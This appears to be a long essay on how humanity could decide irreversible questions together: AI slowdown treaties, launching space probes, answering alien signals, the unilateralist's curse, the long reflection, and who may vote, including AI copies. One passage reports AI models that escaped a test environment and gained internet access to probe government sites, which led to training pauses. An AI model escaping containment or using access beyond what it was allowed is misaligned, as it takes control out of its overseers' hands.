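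A 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, would oversee the agency. The agency's director could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to set the pace of AI for the world. Members would deny advanced AI chips to countries that refused to sign the treaty and help prevent those countries from building superintelligence.

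If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, these terms are reasonable, since a single exception would be fatal. If the risk is 5% or 10%, the treaty is much harder to defend, because the ban has no end date. The drafters call the treaty's numbers best guesses that need further study.

### Companies that pause alone

While governments discuss such plans, a few companies are setting the pace. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI halted some of its training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the halt covered the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.

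OpenAI paused more models in September. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. This was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. During the pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any leading model before continuing its reinforcement learning. OpenAI later resumed training without live internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

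These pauses show that a leading company can stop when it sees a specific danger. Bostrom considers this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But it can last only as long as the company's lead. Leads are currently a few months at most, while many of the optimal pauses in his model last more than a year. A lead as large as Anthropic wants would allow a pause that long, if whoever held it chose to use it for safety.

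A longer pause would require competitors to stop together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised that possibility at a staff meeting in September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The company has since promised proposals for "pacing the frontier", which would combine joint action by AI companies with government measures (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*).

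Joint action carries a legal risk. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, according to the Associated Press, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

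The subscribers have a point, whatever the courts decide. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to give customers less, and a slowdown does that. The usual defense would be that the slowdown protects everyone else from a serious danger. It may, but the four companies are poorly placed to judge, since they profit from speed and would also profit from an agreement that kept new rivals out.

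### What the public wants

In polls about AI, Americans favor caution by wide margins. In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. That fall, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults. In that survey, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it, and 5% wanted fast development with little regulation.

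These majorities are large enough that most Americans probably don't want the fastest possible pace. But both polls were taken before the incidents of 2026, and they cover only one country. People in poorer countries may have more to gain from rapid growth. The questions also leave out the numbers that determine the models' results. Support for waiting might fall if respondents knew that a ten-year delay could deprive them of a cure for their own illness, and it might rise if they thought a launch today had a 50% chance of killing them.

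## Keeping the question open until it is decided

Even if most people want to wait, one party can launch a probe or answer an alien signal before any vote, and it may do so with good intentions. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England. He thought a few could do little harm and would remind him of home. Many other people could have brought in rabbits and hadn't. Austin's rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

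### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use Austin as an example of what they call the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several parties want what is best for everyone, but each can act alone on its own estimate of how much good an action would do. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. The party with the highest estimate acts, and so decides for all of them. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

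Suppose the action would in fact do harm, and each of n parties has a probability p of wrongly judging that it would do good. Each party then holds back with probability 1 − p. If the parties make their mistakes independently, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Each party's chance of misjudging | 5 parties | 100 parties | 10,000 parties |
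|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 99.997% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 99.995% |

To keep the overall chance at 1% with 100 parties, each party could misjudge only about one such case in ten thousand.

Bostrom and his co-authors derive p from the size of the parties' errors, treating each estimate as the action's true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%, and four parties are enough to raise the chance of the action to about 50%.

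Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If any of five parties can block a beneficial project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 41% chance that somebody blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the UN Security Council may be mistakes of this kind, though others reflect national interests.

### What capable AI changes

If every party has capable AI, many more parties will be able to act. Thousands of companies might be able to carry out a project that only five governments could manage without AI, moving the project from the left of the table to the right.

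AI advisers should also improve each party's judgment, and this could matter more than the number of parties. In the bell-curve example, halving the typical error cuts p from 16% to about 2% and raises the number of parties needed to reach even odds from four to 30. Cutting the error to a third raises that number to about 500. These gains depend on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are in a bell curve, so an adviser that is usually excellent but occasionally wildly wrong would help much less.

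A good adviser would also point out that a party's decision to go ahead matters only if every other party holds back. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* sets out this reasoning. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, each of five parties judges it correctly 90% of the time, and anyone who judges it good goes ahead. If one party judges it good, that judgment alone makes it 90% likely to be good. But the other four hold back only if they all judge the project bad, and in that case the chance that it is good is about 1 in 730. So the party should hold back too, even if it doesn't know what the others think. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could do such calculations in practice, but AI advisers could do them easily.

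The next table shows how sharing advisers affects the chance that a harmful action goes ahead, assuming each adviser has a 10% chance of misjudging it and all five parties believe their advisers.

| | Any party may act alone | A majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent advisers | 41% | 0.9% |
| One adviser shared by all five | 10% | 10% |

When five parties share an adviser, it is less likely that at least one of them gets it wrong, because they no longer have five separate chances to err. But sharing an adviser makes voting useless, because all five parties agree with the adviser even when it is wrong. A commenter under Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) worries that a few prolific AI systems with similar opinions could dominate society's thinking. If a hundred parties consult copies of the same model, their agreement should count as roughly one opinion.

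Better advice also helps only with honest mistakes. In the earlier example of three parties with 100 units each, A knows the exact odds and launches because it expects to gain from the gamble, so a wiser adviser would only make A more certain of that gain.

### Should a lone party defer to the group?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. A party that could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. It could share its evidence with the others and try to reach agreement, or lower its own estimate as in the example above. It could also keep its opinion but leave the decision to the group by obeying existing law, holding a majority vote among those able to act or, if a vote is impossible, imagining how one would go. Even a rule nobody would accept, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the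 bias, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else.

David Hornbein replied in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* (2020) that people already conform far too much, out of loyalty or fear of punishment. In his view, unilateral action has mostly been good for humanity, and anyone who wants to stop a project should show what specific harm it would do. His heroes include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if people had always followed the principle, the world might not be better off, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. They add that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures.

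Stanislav Petrov, another of Hornbein's heroes, fits the argument less well. Petrov was the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. He defied procedure, but he did it to prevent something irreversible.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks institutions already handle most cases. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, badly regulated fields and new technologies. A self-replicating probe fits all three categories, and no later trial can stop it after launch. Hornbein may therefore be right about most inventions but not about self-replicating probes.

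### What happens if nobody decides

Under the principle of conformity, each party should show restraint, but a party that doubts others will do the same has little reason to comply. The parties can reduce that doubt by changing the default, meaning what happens if they reach no joint decision. For space, the default is probably "seizers keepers", so a party that is nearly ready to launch does well if negotiations fail and has little reason to help them succeed.

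Even inside the solar system, a country could peacefully outgrow all its rivals by capturing a good part of the Sun's energy output, which is about a billion times what reaches Earth. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects that space settlement may come only a few years after people realize it is close.

A moratorium makes "nobody goes" the default instead. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. This case is encouraging, but it was an easy one because the pause lasted less than a year and the people who had to comply were colleagues who wanted to get back to work. Parties competing for galaxies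 would have much more to gain by cheating.

MacAskill suggests agreeing on a delay before anyone has much to lose by it. Restrictions on space resources could take effect only once AI begins to improve itself explosively, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A new space treaty could also make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and he thinks such a clause might meet little resistance today. Even so, he thinks the world probably won't delay.

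The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt, in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), would instead delay any irreversible expansion until there are proven safeguards against suffering. This directs attention to the right problem, but the parties would still have to agree on what counts as proof, and someone who opposes expansion altogether could always demand more proof.

No delay will work once the first probes have left. As *What to do in a vulnerable universe* points out, expansion would probably produce independent civilizations, which would have no reason to wait for a decision on Earth.

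### Who gains from waiting

A moratorium is itself a shared choice, and it benefits some people at the expense of others. The 78-year-old in the previous section loses most of what a fast launch of superintelligence could offer. Someone who wants humanity to stay on Earth forever gets their wish for as long as the ban lasts.

A pause can also change who would win a later race. Suppose two parties hold equal resources today, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 5%. After a 20-year ban on launches, the first holds 72% of the total. Since Sandberg found that the richer side can take everything in an open race, the slower-growing party has reason to oppose a ban that limits launches but not growth. The parties could agree in advance to fix their claims to space according to what each holds when the ban begins, but the faster-growing party would then object that it is giving up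 resources it could have won.

Present-day moratoria show the same pattern. The Secure World Foundation's *Space Sustainability and Policy* (2025) argues for continuing a moratorium on missile tests that destroy satellites. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2008, so it gives up less by joining a moratorium than a country that has never run such a test.

Even so, having no moratorium favors whoever is ready first, so it isn't neutral. A moratorium can at least be reversed for everyone who outlives it. Whether those who die before it ends are owed something in return is a separate question.

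### Commitments that expire

A ban is easier to accept if it expires automatically. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that no generation may bind the next, so every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years. He took the number from mortality tables, which showed that about half of all living adults would be dead within that time. MacAskill similarly wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless lawmakers renew them, especially those on AI rights and space resources, where nobody yet knows enough to decide well.

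Advanced AI would make 19 years an odd choice. If people lived for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, generations would no longer replace one another on Jefferson's schedule. And if AI produced a century of progress in a decade, a 19-year law would remain in force through nearly two centuries' worth of change. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world's computers have performed a certain amount of computation.

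The best historical example is Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies founded it in 1964 under interim agreements, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below half. Other countries accepted this partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40% and took management of the network away from an American company.

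A powerful country did give up control on roughly the promised schedule, but by 1969 the network already covered every continent. The members could still redistribute votes, whereas no renegotiation could bring back a fleet of launched probes. A temporary agreement on space is therefore safe only if it forbids launches.

The drafters also have to decide what happens if the talks run late, as Intelsat's did. Its interim agreements stayed in force for the four years it took to replace them. If a launch ban simply ended on its expiry date, "seizers keepers" would return, and anyone eager to leave would only have to stall until then. But a ban that continued until the parties agreed on something else could be stalled forever by anyone who liked it. The first kind of stalling seems clearly worse, because it ends in a launch that can't be undone.

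### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed holding the question open for much longer. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes three phases. Humanity would first lower the risk of extinction and keep it low, then go through a "long reflection" to work out what it wants, and only then pursue its full potential. A research agenda quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) suggests that the reflection might take tens of thousands of years, and gives spreading to the stars as an example of a choice that could wait for it. MacAskill once mentioned a million years. Ord's estimate of what is lost through delay implies that waiting that long would put about one galaxy in 5,000 out of reach.

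Robin Hanson attacked the idea in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). He observes that irreversible change is ordinary. Millions of small choices about work, family and technology influence one another, and within a few decades they add up to a society that nobody could realistically change back. Preventing this for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics does, and Hanson thinks that much control would amount to a world government. People would also get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal, and the reflection might never end.

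Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, adds that a society able to spend 10,000 years on philosophy might see no reason to finish. Critics have objected that the long reflection assumes what it sets out to achieve. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that making humanity safe may already require the kind of irreversible decisions that people were supposed to postpone until they had reflected.

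In a comment under Wei Dai's essay, Ord replied that Hanson was attacking a straw man. Neither he nor MacAskill had proposed stopping all change. They wanted to delay radical steps, such as superintelligence or a spread through the galaxy, until people had found a way to make each one safe. Ord didn't want a formal procedure either. He pointed to the last three thousand years, in which people made moral progress through politics, religion and philosophy without anyone in charge.

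This answers the charge of stagnation fairly well, and Hanson allows that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time may be possible. The charge of world government is harder to answer. Ord hopes for the bare minimum of binding international rules, but keeping every party from building superintelligence or launching a probe for thousands of years would take constant monitoring, and more parties would become capable of both as technology improved. A permanent veto also remains a danger. If each of 100 parties has an independent 1% chance of wrongly refusing to end the delay, a unanimity rule has a 63% chance of blocking even a launch that everyone should want.

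In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a 2021 forum discussion, one participant defended the long reflection by comparing it with the alternatives. He accepted that it might never end but thought that extinction or runaway competition would be worse. He added that people can live with stasis, since very little changed for most of human history. Hanson answered that he would prefer unrestrained competition among emulated human brains, a future he has written a book about, to an endless reflection. He also doubted that rules chosen after a long reflection would improve matters. Their disagreement here is mostly about which future is worth having, so better forecasts wouldn't settle it.

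Wei Dai believes more time to think won't be enough. In his view, people are bad at philosophy, don't realize how bad they are and care a great deal about status. He would therefore spend the delay on a "long self-correction" of these flaws. Ord regards this as part of the same project but would make humanity safe first, while Wei Dai doubts that anyone can do that until people have largely corrected themselves.

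Timing may be the biggest practical problem. Ord meant the long reflection to come before superintelligence, and even the ambitious slowdown in AI 2040 delays superintelligence by only about a decade. *The most important thing we'll ever do* proposes that superintelligent AI philosophers study ethics before anyone takes over space, which might greatly shorten the wait. But this requires building superintelligence, one of the steps Ord wanted to delay, and the people judging the AI's philosophy would still have the flaws on Wei Dai's list. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes a society that is safe, keeps many futures possible and lets better arguments win over time, without having decided which future to aim for.

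### Signs that a moratorium is failing

Quiet preparation is the easiest sign to miss. A ban on launches may leave everything before the launch legal, so a party can build probes, store fuel and pick targets without breaking a promise. The parties should track how long each of them would need to launch after deciding to cheat. If that time falls from ten years to a week for one party, the others no longer have time to respond, even though inspectors who look only for launches would still report full compliance.

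Exemptions weaken a ban more openly. One version of MacAskill's treaty clause would allow scientific missions beyond the solar system, but a probe that can build instruments from local rock might also be able to build copies of itself. After an international ban on commercial whaling took effect in the 1980s, Japan kept killing whales under research permits and sold the meat. An exemption deserves suspicion when its main users opposed the ban, or when the exempt activity starts growing as soon as the ban begins.

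A moratorium can also fail by lasting too long. If the parties keep renewing it every 20 years without discussion, they will stay home indefinitely without ever having decided to. At each renewal, they should be able to say what they have learned since the last one and what finding would persuade them to lift the ban. If they give the same reasons twice in a row and nobody has done new research, they are no longer using the moratorium to reach a decision.

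## Who has a say, and what the losers are owed

Before a moratorium ends, the parties have to agree on who will take part in the decision that replaces it. They can't settle this with a vote, because they would first have to decide who may vote, and a vote on that question would raise the same problem. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

The question of who should have a vote comes up in ordinary politics. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* discusses the 1998 Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland approved it in referendums, while the British government acted for the people of Great Britain. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called either electorate arbitrary. Both could be committed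 democrats, but majority rule can't settle their dispute, because they disagree about which majority counts.

The endless series of votes is a less serious problem than it seems. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, imagine a monarch who sets up free debate and fair voting just before handing over power. Nobody voted for these rules, and a vote might have rejected them. The people's first decision under them is still democratic, so a fair decision can have an undemocratic starting point. But the monarch could also have given the vote only to a few cousins, and we can't explain what would be wrong with that without saying what a vote is for.

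### Everyone affected, or everyone under orders

One answer is that people should have a say in whatever affects their lives. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren traces the idea to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all." The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that a decision's effects depend on its outcome, which depends on who votes. He therefore proposed including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which in practice would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything.

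A narrower answer is that people should have a say in the rules that others force them to obey. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) applies this all-subjected principle to immigration. Border guards use force against foreigners as well as citizens, so a state that calls itself democratic owes both groups a say in its border policy. It owes foreigners that say even if they would have good reason to accept the policy anyway, because an enlightened autocrat could also write such a policy. Abizadeh concludes that the group of people a democracy must answer to has no natural limit.

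The two principles give these electorates for the three choices:

| Choice | People affected | People under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding into space | All humans, future settlers, beings the settlers create, residents of other galaxies | Anyone whom a launch ban would stop |
| Answering an alien signal | All humans and the aliens | Anyone with a transmitter, if there is a ban |
| Limiting AI | Everyone, including people who would die waiting for a cure | Developers, owners of chips, and any country that the limit binds without its agreement |

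The last column has a serious gap. If no law bans answering the aliens, a party that answers them gives nobody an order, so the all-subjected principle gives nobody else a say, even though the answer settles the matter for everyone. A defender could reply that a law permitting the answer also forbids others to stop it by force, so they are under orders too. With that change, both principles include almost every living human.

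The two principles still give different results for aliens. A radio message affects its recipients without commanding them to do anything, so they should have a say under the first principle but not the second. But if humans claim an inhabited galaxy and keep its residents out of part of it, those residents are in the same position as Abizadeh's foreigners at the border and should have a say under either principle.

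*Who Should Decide?* (2024) rejects both principles as general answers. It cites Nozick's example of a person choosing whom to marry, where the rejected suitors may be heartbroken but don't get a vote. Job candidates don't vote on whom to hire either, although the decision affects them most. Being affected may matter more to how people should decide than to who decides. The marriage example is a weak objection here, because choosing a spouse is a private matter and nobody has a similar right to answer aliens on everyone's behalf. But the distinction between who decides and how they should decide is useful for beings that can't vote, since voters can still take their interests into account.

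Equal votes can also be unfair when people have very different amounts at stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, would weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects that person. In the earlier example about superintelligence, a long wait raised the 25-year-old's chance of seeing a successful launch by 19 percentage points and lowered the 78-year-old's by 26. If those figures measure their stakes, this rule would give the 78-year-old about 1.4 votes for each vote the 25-year-old gets.

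Weighting votes by stake invites manipulation, though. If property counts as a stake, someone who has bought 1,000 galaxies gets 500 times the weight of someone who owns the average of two. Angell and Huseby answer that more money doesn't necessarily mean a stronger interest, and that a poor group's traditional way of life can outweigh a billionaire's investment. That is reasonable, but somebody would have to measure the stakes, and whoever did would have more power than any voter.

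### People who don't exist yet

Future people have a great deal at stake in all three choices, and they may far outnumber us. If a trillion people live after us, today's 10 billion are about 1% of everyone affected.

The decision also determines who these people will be. If humanity expands, people will live on distant planets who would never have existed otherwise, whereas if it stays home, there will be nobody to leave out or to complain. A voter who wants to count only the people who will actually exist must know the outcome before knowing whose interests to count. Goodin's proposal to include everyone who might be affected doesn't work well here, because the number of merely possible people has no limit.

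*Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* concludes that in such cases, adding up interests must at some point give way to an "epistemic" model of democracy, in which voting is a way to find the right answer. The living would then vote on what they owe to future people, instead of trying to work out how those people would have voted.

### Minds that multiply

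Nobody knows whether AI systems have moral status, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. If they do, they may deserve protection from suffering and perhaps a vote. Forethought expects that digital beings with full political rights would soon hold almost all the votes, because they can multiply much faster than humans. It also expects companies to train their AI systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. If they do, an AI's failure to ask for a vote would be little evidence that it doesn't deserve one.

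A demand would not prove much either, because a company could train a million systems to favor its own policy, and all of them might support it sincerely. So moral status is a better argument for protecting AI systems than for letting them vote while somebody else controls what they want. But excluding digital minds forever would also be hard to defend, because they may eventually be most of the minds that exist, and they would live under laws they had no part in making.

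Restricting the vote to humans doesn't remove the problem, because it may become possible to run a copy of a human mind on a computer. Someone who moved to a computer at 90 would presumably want to keep voting. If that person makes a copy, the copy has the same memories and opinions, and the same argument for a vote. It will also vote the same way, at least at first, without anyone having to bribe or threaten it.

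Suppose there are N ordinary voters and one party makes k loyal copies, each with a vote. The copies hold a fraction k/(N + k) of all votes. With 10 billion ordinary voters, that gives:

| Loyal copies | Their share of the votes |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9% |
| 10 billion | 50% |
| 100 billion | 91% |
| 1 trillion | 99% |

If every copy could make another copy each day, a single mind would become more than 10 billion in 34 days. If copies could vote, a party that had lost the argument at the start of a campaign could gain a majority by election day by copying its supporters.

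Other parties could protect themselves by copying too. If every copy takes the same amount of resources to make, and all parties use everything they have to make copies, each party's share of the votes will equal its share of resources. The rule would still be one mind, one vote, but the rich would have gained their majority by making more copies, and everyone would have used resources to make voters instead of something better.

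### Voters from other civilizations

Humans can't ask an unknown civilization whether it wants to hear from them, because asking would already be contact. Even after contact, an answer from a civilization 1,000 light-years away would arrive at least 2,000 years after humans sent the question.

Giving each individual one vote would make little sense. A civilization of 100 trillion would outvote 10 billion humans by 10,000 to one, while a civilization that had merged into a single mind would have one vote. Requiring it would also go against Bostrom's warning that humans shouldn't insist on their own rule for weighing claims. To settle a border between two civilizations, it seems better to seek each side's agreement than to pool their votes.

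### Three remedies and how to abuse them

*A fixed roll.* The parties could list everyone entitled to vote on a certain date and give no vote to anyone created later. Making a hundred billion new copies would then add no votes. If the organizers announced the date in advance, however, parties would rush to make copies before it, so the organizers would have to choose a date that had already passed. A fixed roll also becomes less fair with time. If nobody died and the population grew by 2% a year, the people on the roll would be only 14% of the population after a century, yet would still have all the votes. A fixed roll is tolerable for a single decision in the near future, but a permanent one would create a ruling class.

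Under a rule of *one vote per lineage*, an original and all its copies would share a single vote, so nobody could gain votes by copying themselves. The same rule could cover AI systems, with all copies of one model counting as one voter. But a party could make small changes to each copy and register it as a new person, or design children who were certain to agree with their parent. The officials who decided how much difference makes a new lineage could swing an election. The rule could also be cruel to a copy that has lived its own life for 50 years, which may disagree with the original about everything and still hold only a fraction of a vote. An attacker could make altered copies of a rival, who would then have to share a vote with them.

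*Trustees for the absent.* Trustees could speak for future people, for AI systems that can't yet speak freely, and for aliens. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can review and advise public bodies but can't overrule them. Trustees with votes would be more powerful and more tempting to capture, because those they represent can't dismiss or contradict them. Supporters and opponents of expansion would both claim to speak for the unborn. If trustees held just 10% of the votes and voted together, they would decide any question that split the other voters more evenly than about 56 to 44.

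For a first decision, a voter roll fixed at a past date seems the safest of these options because it leaves officials the least to interpret. Trustees could then have the right to see the evidence, demand reasons and delay an irreversible act, but not to vote. The company that built an AI system should not be its trustee.

### Whether a decision can bind someone who can't leave

Even if exactly the right people could vote, the losing side would still need a reason to accept the result. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, explain that legitimacy can mean either that an institution has the right to rule or merely that people believe it does. A government with very persuasive AI might convince people that it has the right to rule when it doesn't.

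Actual consent would be the clearest source of that right, but most people have never consented to their government. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, observes that if authority required actual consent, people would owe obedience to hardly any state's decisions. Even explicit consent may mean little. Buchanan and Keohane note that weak countries join the World Trade Organization because staying out would harm them too much, so their choice is hardly free. Someone who rejects a decision about the whole universe has nowhere else to go, so staying can't count as agreement. Actual consent therefore binds only the people who agreed, and waiting for everyone to agree gives each person a veto.

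A fair procedure could bind people who never agreed, since everyone had the same chance to influence the result. Estlund objects that a coin flip is also perfectly fair, and nobody would use one to decide whether to risk the human race. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, he adds that debating first doesn't help if only fairness matters, because people could still flip a coin afterwards. One reply is that a vote, unlike a coin, tends to select what most people think best. That does distinguish the two, but a dissenter who thinks the majority is about to destroy everything will want to know whether the majority is likely to be right.

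Good results alone don't seem to make a decision binding on everyone. The losers usually lost because they disagree about what is good, so they would deny that the decision was legitimate. Handing the question to a superintelligent AI wouldn't help, even if the AI knew the answer. Estlund asks anyone who claims power on the grounds of expertise, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and the same question applies to the AI.

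Another standard is that a decision must rest on reasons no reasonable person could reject. This gives dissenters some protection. For example, a majority couldn't impose its religion on them. But someone has to decide who counts as reasonable. Estlund excludes people who insist on being king or believe that their race should rule others, and few would object. The line is much harder to draw on space expansion. A person who would accept no risk of creating extreme suffering, however small, might seem unreasonable to someone who longs to fill the galaxy, and vice versa.

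Estlund combines several of these ideas. He compares political decisions to a jury's verdict, which binds people even when it is wrong. A jailer shouldn't free a prisoner he believes is innocent, and neighbors shouldn't take revenge on a defendant who was acquitted. The verdict has this force partly because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, tend to be right more often than chance. A political procedure needs a similar tendency, and people must be able to recognize that tendency from any acceptable point of view. Estlund argues that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to such a procedure, the procedure has authority even over people who never consented.

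This is the best of these accounts for a dissenter who can't leave, because the duty doesn't depend on being able to leave. It works better for some questions than for others. A well-run inquiry into whether an experiment could cause vacuum decay might well do better than chance, although nobody could check its accuracy on such disasters, because nobody would survive to record one. But the 25-year-old and the 78-year-old in the earlier example agreed on all the facts and wanted different dates. Estlund would say there can still be a right answer about what is just. If so, the parties need some reason to think their procedure tends to find it, and on questions this new they have little evidence either way.

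Buchanan and Keohane try to avoid such deep agreement. They argue that people can support an institution they think less than fully just, since otherwise they could never cooperate long enough to make it better. They would judge a global institution by whether:

- democratic states that respect rights continue to consent to it, though a few may refuse
- it avoids persistent violations of the least disputed human rights, such as physical security, subsistence and freedom from slavery
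- it provides benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better
- it follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals
- it gives outsiders the reasons and information they need to challenge it, and can change even its goals in response.

An institution that fails on rights, benefits or integrity might still be legitimate if the alternatives were bad enough and it had the means and the will to improve. A council on space could meet much of this practical standard. But almost any council would look good compared with an uncontrolled race to expand into space, and a dictator could use the same comparison to justify his rule. A more open council may also be feasible, and if it is, being better than a race isn't enough for legitimacy.

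The standard also fits space less well than trade, because Buchanan and Keohane had in mind institutions that rarely use force and can correct their mistakes. A council that shot down probes would need a stronger justification than one that published tariff rules, and it could not reverse a mistaken decision to let probes leave.

### The sceptical answer

A sceptic can say that no procedure binds people who disagree this deeply. Suppose one person thinks that filling the galaxies with life would be the best thing humanity ever did, and another thinks it would be the worst crime in history because of the suffering it would cause. A 52 to 48 vote gives neither of them much reason to change sides. Someone who loses a vote on taxes can campaign again next year or move abroad, but a loss on expansion may be permanent, and a person who expects an enormous crime may feel obliged to resist it.

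The usual reply is that failing to decide also imposes an outcome, because whoever launches first then decides for everyone, and the dissenters have even less say than they had in the vote. That is true, and it refutes any sceptic who thinks that doing nothing leaves everybody free. But the sceptic may claim only that the losers have no duty to obey. The need for a decision doesn't prove otherwise, because it doesn't give any particular group the authority to decide.

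Even if the modest claim is right, it allows more collective action than it seems to. People may stop a reckless neighbor from burning down the street without having any general authority over the neighbor. Likewise, B and C could stop A from risking their lives, whether or not A had agreed to their procedure. Launching over someone's objection is harder to justify, because it imposes a danger instead of preventing one. So a sceptic could accept some bans on launches while rejecting any majority's right to approve a launch.

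This argument doesn't carry over neatly to the pace of technology. A ban on superintelligence protects people from a dangerous machine, but it may also keep a dying person from the only cure. Either side can say that the other is imposing the harm. Here the two sides do need a procedure that the losers have reason to accept, and the strength of that reason depends partly on how the winners treat them.

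### What the outvoted can claim

The losers can demand a hearing, in which the others listen to their case before the vote and answer it in public. Buchanan and Keohane suggest borrowing from administrative law, in which agencies publish a proposed rule and invite comments on it. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. In both cases, people should suspect the worst. A hearing can be a sham if the winners have already made up their minds. One sign that hearings are real is that they sometimes change the proposal.

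Some losses would be easy to compensate. A century's delay puts about one galaxy in 50 million out of reach, so a person with the average allotment of 100 billion stars would lose about 2,000 of them in expectation. If people who wanted to leave at once lost the vote, the winners could replace those stars from their own shares with little loss to themselves.

People who may die during a delay are much harder to compensate, because whatever they receive has to reach them while they are still alive. The parties could spend heavily on ordinary medicine and let AI systems that are already safe enough work on the diseases of old age. They owe these people at least that much, since a delay protects the young partly at the expense of the old and sick. The two sides might settle how much more would be fair by bargaining. Other losers don't want anything the winners could offer. A person who believes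 that humans should leave the stars alone gains nothing from extra stars, though a large permanent reserve might be worth something to them.

*Protected minimums.* No majority, however large, should enslave or torture the losers or take away what they need to live. These limits should also protect beings without a vote, who can't defend themselves at the next election. But a long list of minimums could amount to a veto, as a right to face no risk would. And a right to life doesn't determine when to launch superintelligence, because people could die from either a hasty launch or a long wait.

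The losers should have a chance to reopen the matter, and good reasons to do so include new evidence and the arrival of people who were missing from the original roll. They can't reasonably demand a new vote every month until they win, because then nobody could rely on any decision. They have a stronger claim to delay beforehand if the decision can't be reversed. Opponents of a launch can't try again after losing, as opponents of a ban can at its next renewal, so it is fair for them to ask for better evidence and a longer hearing before the first probe leaves.

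## Which decision rule to use

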